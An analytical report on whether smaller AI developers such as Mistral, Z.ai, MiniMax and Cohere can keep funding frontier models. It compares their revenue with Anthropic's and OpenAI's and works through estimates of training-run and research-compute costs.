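# Can AI developers with small revenue keep paying for frontier models?

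## What the question asks, and who the smaller developers are

Companies in the United States, China, Europe and Canada develop general-purpose AI models, which learn from very large amounts of text, code and images and can then answer questions, write software or work through long tasks on a computer. Their sales differ greatly. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had sales running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mistral, a French developer, forecast in April 2026 that its sales would reach $80 million a month by the end of the year (Deutscher, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*, 2026). That would be just under $1 billion a year, about one eighty-fourth of Anthropic's annual rate.

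Developing a model of a given quality takes roughly as much computing for a small company as for a large one. If a new model cost $1 billion, a figure used here only for illustration, Anthropic would take in that much from customers in four or five days. Mistral, in Paris, would need more than a year of sales at its target pace, with nothing left for salaries or for running the model. This report asks whether Mistral and developers in a similar position, such as Z.ai and MiniMax in China or Cohere in Canada, can keep paying for models close to the best in the world. The answer depends a good deal on what "close" and "keep paying" mean.

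### How a model developer spends and earns money

A developer's largest cost is computing. In training, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model (its parameters) to improve its output. The final training run produces the model that customers use, but the developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data. Together, these are called research compute. After release, the developer runs the finished model to answer users, which is called inference, and every answer takes chip time.

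Inference costs rise and fall with sales, whereas a developer pays for research before the first sale and spends the same amount however many people use the model. The serving margin is the revenue left after inference and the other direct costs of service, and the developer has to pay for research compute from that margin or with outside money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing in 2025 at roughly half research and half inference, with a larger research share the year before. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They often rent under compute commitments, which are contracts for future capacity that may oblige the developer to pay whether or not it uses what it reserved.

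AI developers earn revenue in a few ways. Individuals and office workers buy subscriptions at a fixed monthly price, so heavy users pay the same as light ones but cost the AI developer more to serve. Software developers buy metered access, which lets their own programs send text to the model over the internet, and pay according to how much text is sent and received. Large organisations sign enterprise contracts, which may combine subscriptions and metered access with security guarantees and support. PitchBook (2026) put the enterprise share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80%. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over the twelve months to September 2026. Together they brought in at least $2.5 billion, more than double a full year's revenue at Mistral's target pace.

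Mistral's product list looks similar. It sells cloud access to its models, a coding and office agent named Vibe, and tools for companies to build custom models. It had more than 125 enterprise clients in September 2026, including Airbus and the bank HSBC. One difference is that customers can run Vibe on their own machines, which helps in industries where regulators restrict where data may go.

Both figures in the opening comparison are run rates, which scale revenue from a recent short period up to a year. Anthropic annualises 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges, using internal data that no outside party has verified. Its recognised revenue, the amount that accounting rules allow it to book for a past period, was much lower, at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The two measures inevitably differ in a company growing this fast. Morningstar's *How Anthropic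 makes money* puts the July run rate at more than $65 billion, although the quarter that had just ended brought in a little over $11.5 billion. The July figure was a fair guide to the months around it, since it implied a bit more than $16 billion a quarter and Anthropic booked $17.0 billion for July to September. It did not show what the company had earned over the previous year. Mistral's figure is less certain still because it is a forecast for a future month.

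### What counts as the frontier, and who counts as small

"Frontier" refers to the most capable AI models. Strictly, it means the best model in the world, which no smaller developer has. That definition is a poor test of whether a business can last, because the leading developers keep overtaking one another.

A looser reading of the question allows a lag. A follower's lag on a test is the time since a leader's model first reached the score that the follower's model reaches today. Different tests give different lags, so "a year behind" is always an approximation. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said on French radio on 8 October 2026 that his company was only "a few months" from catching the American leaders. Two days earlier, Mistral had launched Mistral Large 4, which it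 trained with far more computing than its predecessors. Mensch was promoting a product, and his figure is a forecast rather than a measured lag, but this debate is about gaps of roughly that size.

A developer that stays a year or two behind the leader needs far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity was equivalent to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A company one year behind OpenAI in 2025 therefore needed less than a quarter as many chips, and a company two years behind needed about 6% as many. OpenAI also used its chips to serve customers, so these figures overstate what a follower with few users has to buy for research. But the follower's requirement grows as fast as the leader's did, only later. A company that could afford 386,000 chips in 2025 would need about 1.7 million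 in 2026 to stay one year behind.

A smaller developer can also compete to make the best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone may download and run on their own hardware. Anthropic does not permit this with Claude. The developer then competes with fewer and different rivals, and it can win even if the gap to the best closed model stays the same or grows. Mistral became known for its open-weight models, and Deutscher says its Medium 3.5 beats models several times its size on popular coding tests. But a customer who downloads the model and runs it independently may pay its maker nothing.

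Here, a frontier model is one at or very close to the best measured capability at the time of its release, and "near the frontier" means within about a year of that level. Being a leading open-weight model does not by itself make a model a frontier model.

A smaller developer is a company that trains its own general-purpose models and has revenue far below that of Anthropic or OpenAI. This excludes the many firms that adapt or resell other companies' models, which can be good businesses but do not bear the cost of training a frontier model. Whether a company counts as smaller can change over time. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, an annual rate of about three times Mistral's target. A year later, its quarterly revenue was more than fourteen times as large.

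### What "sustainable" can mean

In the strictest sense, a developer is sustainable when it is self-funding, meaning that the profit on current sales pays for the next model. Anthropic managed something like this in the first half of 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated from the company's stock-market prospectus that it had $16.3 billion in revenue and about $3.45 billion in cash left after running costs and equipment. Its sales for each dollar spent on computing had risen from about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026.

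Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to extra capacity that the company took on at short notice. Anthropic's commitments are nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of them falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is 87% of its October run rate of $81 billion in annualised sales, though sales may well grow past that rate. If the test is whether a company can fund itself, even Anthropic passes it only in some quarters.

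Getting that far also took outside money, though less than the headlines suggest. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, which implies it had spent roughly $10 billion more than its customers paid it. A smaller developer hoping to follow the same path might take $10 billion as a crude estimate of the outside money it would need, though that is probably too low for anyone starting now against larger rivals.

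A developer can also last for years without profit if investors keep paying, expecting later sales to reward them, as OpenAI did in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the financial commentator capefearadvisors, uses press reports of an audited statement to put OpenAI's revenue that year at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. According to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026), Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 in a round that nearly doubled its valuation, to more than €21 billion. It plans to spend the money on computing for training. A company's runway is the time its cash lasts at its present rate of loss. With €3 billion, a company has a runway of three years if it loses €1 billion a year, and one year if the loss triples. A longer runway depends on persuading investors again, in competition with companies that can take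 in far more of their money. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, more than twenty times Mistral's round, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The remaining possibility is a backer that does not need the developer to be profitable. A parent company may want good models for its other products, and a government may want a domestic supplier it can rely on in a dispute with the United States or China. Such support can last longer than any investor would wait for a profit. But it can also end when the chief executive or government changes, and the developer has little say in that.

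### Hard cases

This report counts the revenue of the whole company, so Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are not smaller developers. Neither laboratory depends on its own sales of AI models, since each belongs to a parent company with an enormous advertising business and a similarly large fleet of chips. Judged on its own income, Google DeepMind might look like a struggling small firm. Outsiders can only roughly estimate how much of the parent's fleet each laboratory uses. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides capacity between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other AI products.

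DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, is harder to classify, but it belongs among the smaller developers. The hedge fund High-Flyer set it up in 2023 and paid for those models. High-Flyer is rich compared with most start-ups but not compared with Google, and it has no search engine or social network through which to earn the money back. DeepSeek got near the frontier on its parent's money with hardly any need for sales, so its record is weak evidence of whether Mistral or Cohere could do the same out of revenue.

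Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with the stated plan of building superintelligence and selling nothing before that. It raised about $3 billion in its first year. It has no revenue, but it is sustainable in the investors' sense as long as investors believe in the plan. Because it has released no model, outsiders cannot measure how far it is from the frontier. Its funding shows that investors will sometimes back research with no sales, but the company is not evidence that a small developer has kept up.

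### The argument that small developers must drop out

The pessimistic case rests on four premises:

1. The cost of developing a frontier model does not shrink with the size of the company that develops it.
2. A smaller developer's revenue cannot cover that cost.
3. Cheaper methods, above all imitation of stronger models, do not close the gap.
4. Outside money will not cover the difference for ever.

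If all four premises hold, smaller developers must eventually stop building frontier models, whether they close, sell themselves or turn to other work. If any premise fails, at least some of them have a way to continue. The next sections test each premise.

*Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, makes a version of this argument about Mistral. It describes a company that began as a direct rival to OpenAI, lost ground to American and Chinese competitors because it lacked computing power and funding, and now grows by selling European "sovereignty", meaning AI that European customers can keep under their own control. Mensch describes a company that is about to catch up, with a larger model and new capital. Both accounts can be true for a while. A company may sell sovereignty because it fell behind, then use the money from those sales,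 and from the investors they attract, to close some of the gap.

Some premises depend more than others on how the terms are defined. The premise that cheap imitation fails is easy to believe if the goal is the best model in the world, since a copy cannot lead, but it is much less obvious if being a year behind is good enough. The premise that backers won't pay for ever is reasonable for investors who want their money back, but doubtful for a state that regards a domestic model as a matter of security.

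The claim about cost looks the safest of the four, but it is also ambiguous. A final training run of a given size costs about the same for any developer, apart from discounts on chips and power, but developers have some choice over how many experiments to run around it. A small company may run fewer because it picks better ones, because others have already published the answers, or because it cannot afford more. In the last case, it may save money now but end up with a weaker model.

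## What one frontier model costs to develop

People use "the cost of a model" to mean three very different sums. The smallest is the cost of the final training run. Research compute is a larger sum, and a company's total spending also includes salaries, sales and inference.

Confusing the cost of final training runs with the cost of all research compute, or with a company's whole compute bill, can make one company look ten or a hundred times as efficient as another. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final runs in 2024 but about $5 billion on all research compute, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill, which includes inference, was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You). Developers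 rarely publish such figures, so most of those below are outsiders' estimates.

### How to cost a final training run

Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting the arithmetic operations the chips perform. A convenient example is 10^26 operations, the number that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use to decide which models count as frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

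To turn operations into dollars, Denain and Wu need the chip's peak speed, the price of renting it for an hour, and its utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and it is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The formula is:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

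Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, has a peak speed of about 9.9×10^14 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it runs at about 4×10^14. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

A developer with 32,000 such chips could finish in three months. One with fewer chips could take longer, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, because chips and methods improve in the meantime and a run started later would overtake the first. Even over nine months, 69 million chip-hours require almost 11,000 chips running day and night.

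The result depends heavily on the assumed price and utilisation. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and, for the main part of training, 15% to 35% utilisation. Their utilisation range is low because it describes the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 operations, and estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. These estimates imply a price of almost exactly $2 per chip-hour and higher utilisation than the example assumes.

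| Assumptions | Useful operations per chip per second | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4.0×10^14 | $2.00 | $139 million |
| Denain and Wu, cheapest combination | 3.5×10^14 | $1.50 | $120 million |
| Denain and Wu, dearest combination | 1.5×10^14 | $3.00 | $560 million |
| Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 | 5.6×10^14 | $1.99 | $98 million |

The most expensive combination is unlikely because it pairs the lowest utilisation with the highest price. For a developer with good engineers and ordinary access to chips, $100 million to $250 million is a reasonable range.

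Newer hardware should push the figure down. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), performance per dollar of chip spending has risen by 49% a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If rents had followed purchase prices exactly, the example run would now cost about $70 million. But rents also depend on how scarce capacity is, and Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 came largely from capacity it took on at short notice. Assuming $2 per H100-hour is therefore cautious for a developer with a long contract for new chips, but it may be too low for one that needs capacity at short notice.

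Chips, however, run less efficiently during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns by predicting the next piece of a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The lower efficiency comes from generating the text of all those attempts. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in the body of their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix, and they do not explain the difference.

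Utilisation can matter more than the price of chips. If half of the 10^26 operations are reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, that half takes 140 million chip-hours and costs $280 million, and the whole run costs about $350 million. Two runs with the same number of operations can therefore differ in cost by a factor of two or three.

### How fast the cost of a run has grown

The main historical study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), uses three methods to estimate the cost of models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

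The method Cottier and colleagues prefer treats chips as equipment that loses value each year as better ones appear. It charges a training run only for the value the chips lose while the run occupies them, plus electricity. They assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. If a chip and its share of the servers and network cost $40,000 (a round number for illustration), their formula gives a charge of about $12,900 for a year of use, or roughly $1.50 an hour before electricity. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million.

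The second method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting from a cloud company, as in the worked example. Its estimates were about twice as high on average as the first method's, partly because big developers own their chips or negotiate rates below the public price. The growth rates were similar, though, with costs rising from 2016 by a factor of 2.4 a year under the first method and 2.5 under the second.

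The third method adds the cost of experiments and research staff, and covers only four models. Staff pay, including share awards, made up 29% to 49% of the total, and electricity made up no more than 6%.

Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have taken about $800 million, twenty times the estimated cost of the training run. OpenAI could use those chips for other work afterwards, so the lower figure is the fair one for GPT-4. But someone had to pay for the hardware up front. A developer that rents chips avoids that outlay, but usually has to commit to ongoing payments.

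If training costs grow 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they will reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027, as Cottier and colleagues forecast. They concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had claimed that a single training run would cost close to a billion dollars as early as 2024.

The forecast's target date is weeks away, and publicly known costs are below the forecast. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's model database to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date, in 2023 dollars. That record rose roughly tenfold in the three years and four months from GPT-4 to July 2026, roughly doubling each year. It reached something like $400 million, while the forecast implied about $740 million by that point.

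Epoch AI now estimates on its trends page that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, faster than the 2.4 Cottier and colleagues found. That rate fits Epoch's other figures. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and if chips provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, costs should rise by a factor of about 3.4. Some of the difference between the two estimates comes from the sample, since Cottier and colleagues began in 2016 and included models that played games or generated images. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices are hard to estimate, also raises their rate to about 2.9.

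The slower growth in Poleg's chart may partly reflect missing data. The record can rise only when somebody can estimate the cost of a new model, and the leading developers now disclose very little about their training runs. A company could have spent more than $1 billion on one without outsiders knowing. On the other hand, a trend line fitted to years of data will keep rising quickly for a while after growth in the cost of runs has slowed.

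The pretraining run for Anthropic's next frontier model may be the missing billion-dollar run. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay it by at least six weeks, 机器之心 reports. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, guesses that the run will take about 1.5×10^27 operations. That would cost about $2.1 billion at the prices of the worked example. Nesov has lowered such guesses before, including in the same comment, so the number deserves only modest weight.

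### Research compute beyond the final run

A developer that has budgeted $140 million for a final training run still has to work out how to train the model. Researchers try new ideas on small models, train medium-sized ones to see whether the gains hold at larger scale, generate artificial training data, and abandon models that perform poorly. Epoch AI tried to separate OpenAI's spending on this work from its spending on final runs. It started with the company's 2024 compute expenses, as reported in the press, and subtracted the cost of the final runs for models released from spring 2024 to spring 2025. It counted trial runs done to prepare for a final run as research.

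One company in one year is limited evidence, but MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the two companies' released models. They allowed for a lag of about one quarter because developers pay for a model's training before releasing it. To show the uncertainty, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible prices and utilisation rates.

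The last column below applies each company's share to the worked example. It shows what a company with the same spending pattern would spend on research compute for every $139 million it spends on final runs.

| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Research compute per $139 million of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.4 billion |
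| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $1.1 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $0.6 billion |

So a model whose final run costs $140 million might need $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion of research compute. The round figure of $1 billion in the opening comparison between Anthropic and Mistral is within that range. Neither Chinese company was spending that much. Z.ai's share for final runs comes to about $27 million a year, which would buy only about 2×10^25 operations at the example's prices.

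MiniMax's higher share is uncertain because much of it comes from Hailuo, its video generator, and MiniMax published too little about Hailuo 02 to estimate its size precisely. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, close to the other two. That figure is a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but could not remove its experiments from the denominator.

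Z.ai's share for final runs, by contrast, is probably too high, because the $216 million covers only computing bought from outside suppliers and leaves out research on the company's own machines. All three shares measure spending. Final runs would make up a larger share of the total if it were counted in operations, because they use chips more efficiently than experiments do.

These ratios may not apply to other companies. Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a larger share to final runs than leaders do, because a follower can learn from others which ideas work and skip the failures. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Research also need not grow in proportion to the final run, since a company that doubles the size of its run need not double the number of its experiments. The range of $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion is based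 on three developers, and a fourth might need less.

Cottier and colleagues assumed a far smaller gap. Drawing on GPT-3 and other models of that period, they took the total compute for developing a model to be 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. For the worked example, that would mean roughly $170 million to $560 million. Part of the difference is that they counted only work towards one particular model, whereas Denain and Wu counted a whole year of research, including basic research and models that nobody released. The wider count is closer to what Mistral or Z.ai must fund, because a company that keeps building models also has to pay for the research behind the next one.

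Neither compute figure includes salaries. If research staff still accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, their pay would add between 40% and almost 100% to the compute bill. Cottier and colleagues warn against projecting those shares forward from four models, and pay seems unlikely to have kept up with compute spending at the largest developers. Salaries could still be a large expense for a company with a few hundred researchers and a modest supply of chips.

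### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known low cost figure for training a strong model comes from DeepSeek. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company stated that training the model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Many commentators then compared this figure with the billions that American companies were spending.

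The arithmetic appears sound. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would take a little under two months to run for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At the prices in the worked example, $5.6 million buys about 4×10^24 operations, or 4% of a 10^26 run. DeepSeek's run was efficient, and small by the standards of the largest developers at the time.

The figure covers only the official training run. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out researchers' salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model behind much of the excitement. And it uses the $2 rent instead of the chips' purchase price. At the illustrative $40,000 for a chip with its servers and network, a cluster of 2,048 would cost about $82 million to buy.

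DeepSeek has not published its research compute for V3. If final runs made up the same share of it as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the $5.6 million final run would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. That would still be cheap, and companies other than OpenAI could afford it.

A fair comparison sets the cost of V3's final training run against that of a rival's final run. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced a note from a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months after V3, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. On that basis, DeepSeek's run was perhaps five or ten times cheaper than a comparable one at Anthropic, for a somewhat weaker model. OpenAI's research compute for 2024 cost almost 900 times as much as V3's final run, but that total covers much more than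 one final run.

### Anthropic's statement that its runs are smaller than outsiders thought

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers limit their progress by that measure. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote in a separate post that outsiders tend to overestimate the computing behind Claude, according to 机器之心.

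Nesov's own estimates support this. He had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3×10^26 operations, and after the announcement he roughly halved his estimate of the chips behind them. The thread's author, backslashN, adds that the Anthropic total includes reinforcement learning. A run with a large share of reinforcement learning can cost well over $140 million without passing 10^26 operations.

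Anthropic's "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He supposes that Fable 5 took about 3×10^26 operations, which would cost about $420 million at the example's prices. A smaller developer that wants to match the best Claude model may therefore need to spend more than the typical one costs.

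Kaplan nevertheless expects the size of a run to matter less. According to 机器之心, he attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms and thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier with no run above 10^26 operations. If that happens, the final run would no longer be the obstacle. Mistral's €3 billion round would pay for many runs at $140 million each, or several at $350 million.

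He added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all use it. If just a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 went to research, that tenth would have paid for seven runs the size of the worked example. Cheaper final runs are likely to take up a smaller share of research compute at the leading companies, and OpenAI's 10% from 2024 may already be too high for Anthropic.

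McCandlish used the same figures to argue that 10^26 operations is too high a threshold for regulation and that 10^25 would be better, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) describes. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. This is some evidence that the company was not just trying to look frugal, though it had listed its shares only a month before.

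If he is right about efficiency, other developers could not build a Claude model for the low figure. A smaller developer could pay for the same 10^26 operations and get a weaker model, because it would lack the methods Anthropic found through years of experiments. Some of those methods spread through publications, departing staff and the models themselves, but the smaller developer has to pay for research compute to find the rest.

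## How the revenue of smaller developers compares with Anthropic's and OpenAI's

Whether a smaller developer's revenue can cover $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion of research compute for a new model depends on how large that revenue is and how fast it is growing. Companies are hard to compare on this because they publish different kinds of figures.

### Why one column will not do

Besides run-rate and recognised revenue, companies publish the total value of their signed contracts and their targets. Signed contracts may cover several years. A five-year, $100 million contract adds the full $100 million to the contract total at once, but only about $20 million a year to recognised revenue. A target is what managers hope, or at best plan, to achieve.

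Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show that run-rate revenue can be much higher than recognised revenue. The company told investors in mid-October that its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). The stock-market filing of 2 November corrected this to $16.956 billion. That is $67.8 billion a year, compared with a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October.

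Most of the $13 billion difference comes from timing, because the quarter's revenue centres on mid-August and October's run rate on mid-October. Both figures are right if sales grew about 9% a month in between.

Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, less than half its run rate. That total combines $33.2 billion from the first nine months of 2026 with about $2.1 billion from the last quarter of 2025. Revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion.

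*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying 28 days of usage charges by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12. For example, $5 billion of usage and $1.33 billion of subscriptions, which are invented but plausible amounts, would give a run rate of about $81 billion. An extra $100 million of usage in those 28 days would raise the run rate by $1.3 billion, which is more than Mistral hopes to sell in a year.

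Anthropic's run rate can change a lot in a single month. Ehsan puts it at about $71 billion at the end of September, at most 9% above July's figure of more than $65 billion. It then rose 14% in October alone. Anthropic warns in the filing that its run rate will grow more slowly, possibly much more slowly.

The run rate can also include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. Anthropic estimated that these customers supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of nine months' revenue.

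OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies count some sales differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that when a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. In September 2026, OpenAI gave investors a figure of $70 billion, calculated using Anthropic's method, compared with $50 billion under its own. Under Anthropic's method, the two companies had about the same revenue at the end of that month.

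The choice also affects Mistral's figure, since Microsoft resells its models. But it changed OpenAI's figure by a factor of 1.4, and Mistral's revenue differs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's by a much larger factor.

### The figures by company

Z.ai and MiniMax both file accounts in Hong Kong, so their revenue figures are the most reliable among the smaller developers. The table below gives their 2025 results because Anthropic and OpenAI have figures for the same year. Z.ai and MiniMax both more than doubled their sales that year, so these results may be a poor guide to their current revenue.

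| Company | Kind of figure | Period or date | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recognised revenue | 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion | Stock-market prospectus |
| Anthropic | Recognised revenue | July to September 2026 | $16.956 billion | Stock-market prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic | Run rate | 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | Stock-market prospectus, not independently verified |
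| OpenAI | Recognised revenue | 2025 | $13.07 billion | Press reports of an audited statement |
| OpenAI | Revenue for the quarter | July to September 2026 | about $10 billion | Leak |
| OpenAI | Run rate | End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Leak |
| Mistral | Run rate | Early 2025 | about €18 million | Company statement |
| Mistral | Run rate | February 2026 | above €370 million | Company statement |
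| Mistral | Target for monthly sales, times 12 | December 2026 | $960 million | Company forecast |
| Cohere | Run rate | End of 2025 | about $240 million | Investor memo seen by CNBC |
| Z.ai | Recognised revenue | 2025 | 724 million yuan (about $100 million) | Hong Kong annual results |
| MiniMax | Recognised revenue | 2025 | about $79 million | Hong Kong annual results |

OpenAI has not published either of its 2026 figures. The $10 billion for the third quarter comes from an unnamed person familiar with what the company told investors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That was almost 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

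Sources told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion, had barely moved in two months and was 20% below what the company had hoped for (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). If the 20% is exact, OpenAI had planned for about $62 billion. Its recognised revenue can still rise while its run rate is flat, because $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than the company reportedly took in from July to September.

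Mistral, founded in 2023, has grown the fastest of the companies in the table, though its early 2025 figure is also the oldest. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l'IA d'entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) gives its annual recurring revenue as about €18 million in early 2025 and more than €370 million in February 2026, with a target of more than €930 million for 2026. These look like conversions of $20 million, $400 million and $1 billion. If so, the target agrees well with Mistral's April forecast.

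All of these figures are run rates or forecasts. Mistral's recognised revenue for 2026 will be well below $960 million even if it hits the target, because it would reach that pace only in December. If its monthly sales rise steadily from about $33 million in February to $80 million in December, its revenue for the year would be about $650 million.

Mistral's figures also do not separate model sales from sales of computing capacity. The distinction will matter more as Mistral's cloud business grows. The company planned to launch a computing platform in 2026 and to invest €4 billion in data centres in France and Sweden. Customers who rent Mistral's chips add to its revenue but may not use its models, so model revenue could be growing more slowly than the total.

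### Whether the gap is widening

Z.ai and MiniMax can be compared with the larger developers on recognised revenue for 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in 2025, from about $380 million in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). In 2024, MiniMax booked about $30 million and Z.ai booked 312 million yuan, or about $43 million.

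The closest match to Mistral's February run rates is four times Anthropic's revenue from January to March, because the middle of that quarter falls in February. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue works out to about $370 million in 2025 and $4.7 billion in 2026. The last row compares Mistral's target for December with Anthropic's run rate in October.

| Smaller developer | Anthropic's revenue as a multiple, earlier | Anthropic's revenue as a multiple, later |
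|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2024 and 2025 | 12 | 58 |
| Z.ai, 2024 and 2025 | 9 | 45 |
| Mistral, February 2025 and February 2026 | 75 | 47 |
| Mistral, February 2026 and December 2026 | 47 | 84, if Mistral meets its target |

The Chinese companies grew quickly in 2025, MiniMax by a factor of 2.6 and Z.ai by 2.3, but still fell much further behind. Mistral gained on Anthropic that year because its sales rose twentyfold, though from a very small base. It has probably lost that ground since, because it planned to multiply its sales by 2.4 between February and December 2026, while Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold between the end of 2025 and October 2026. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* puts Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 at about $9 billion.

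The last row already favors Mistral, because it assumes that Anthropic's run rate does not grow in November and December and that Mistral reaches its own target on time. To keep the gap at 47, Mistral would need sales of $1.7 billion a year by December.

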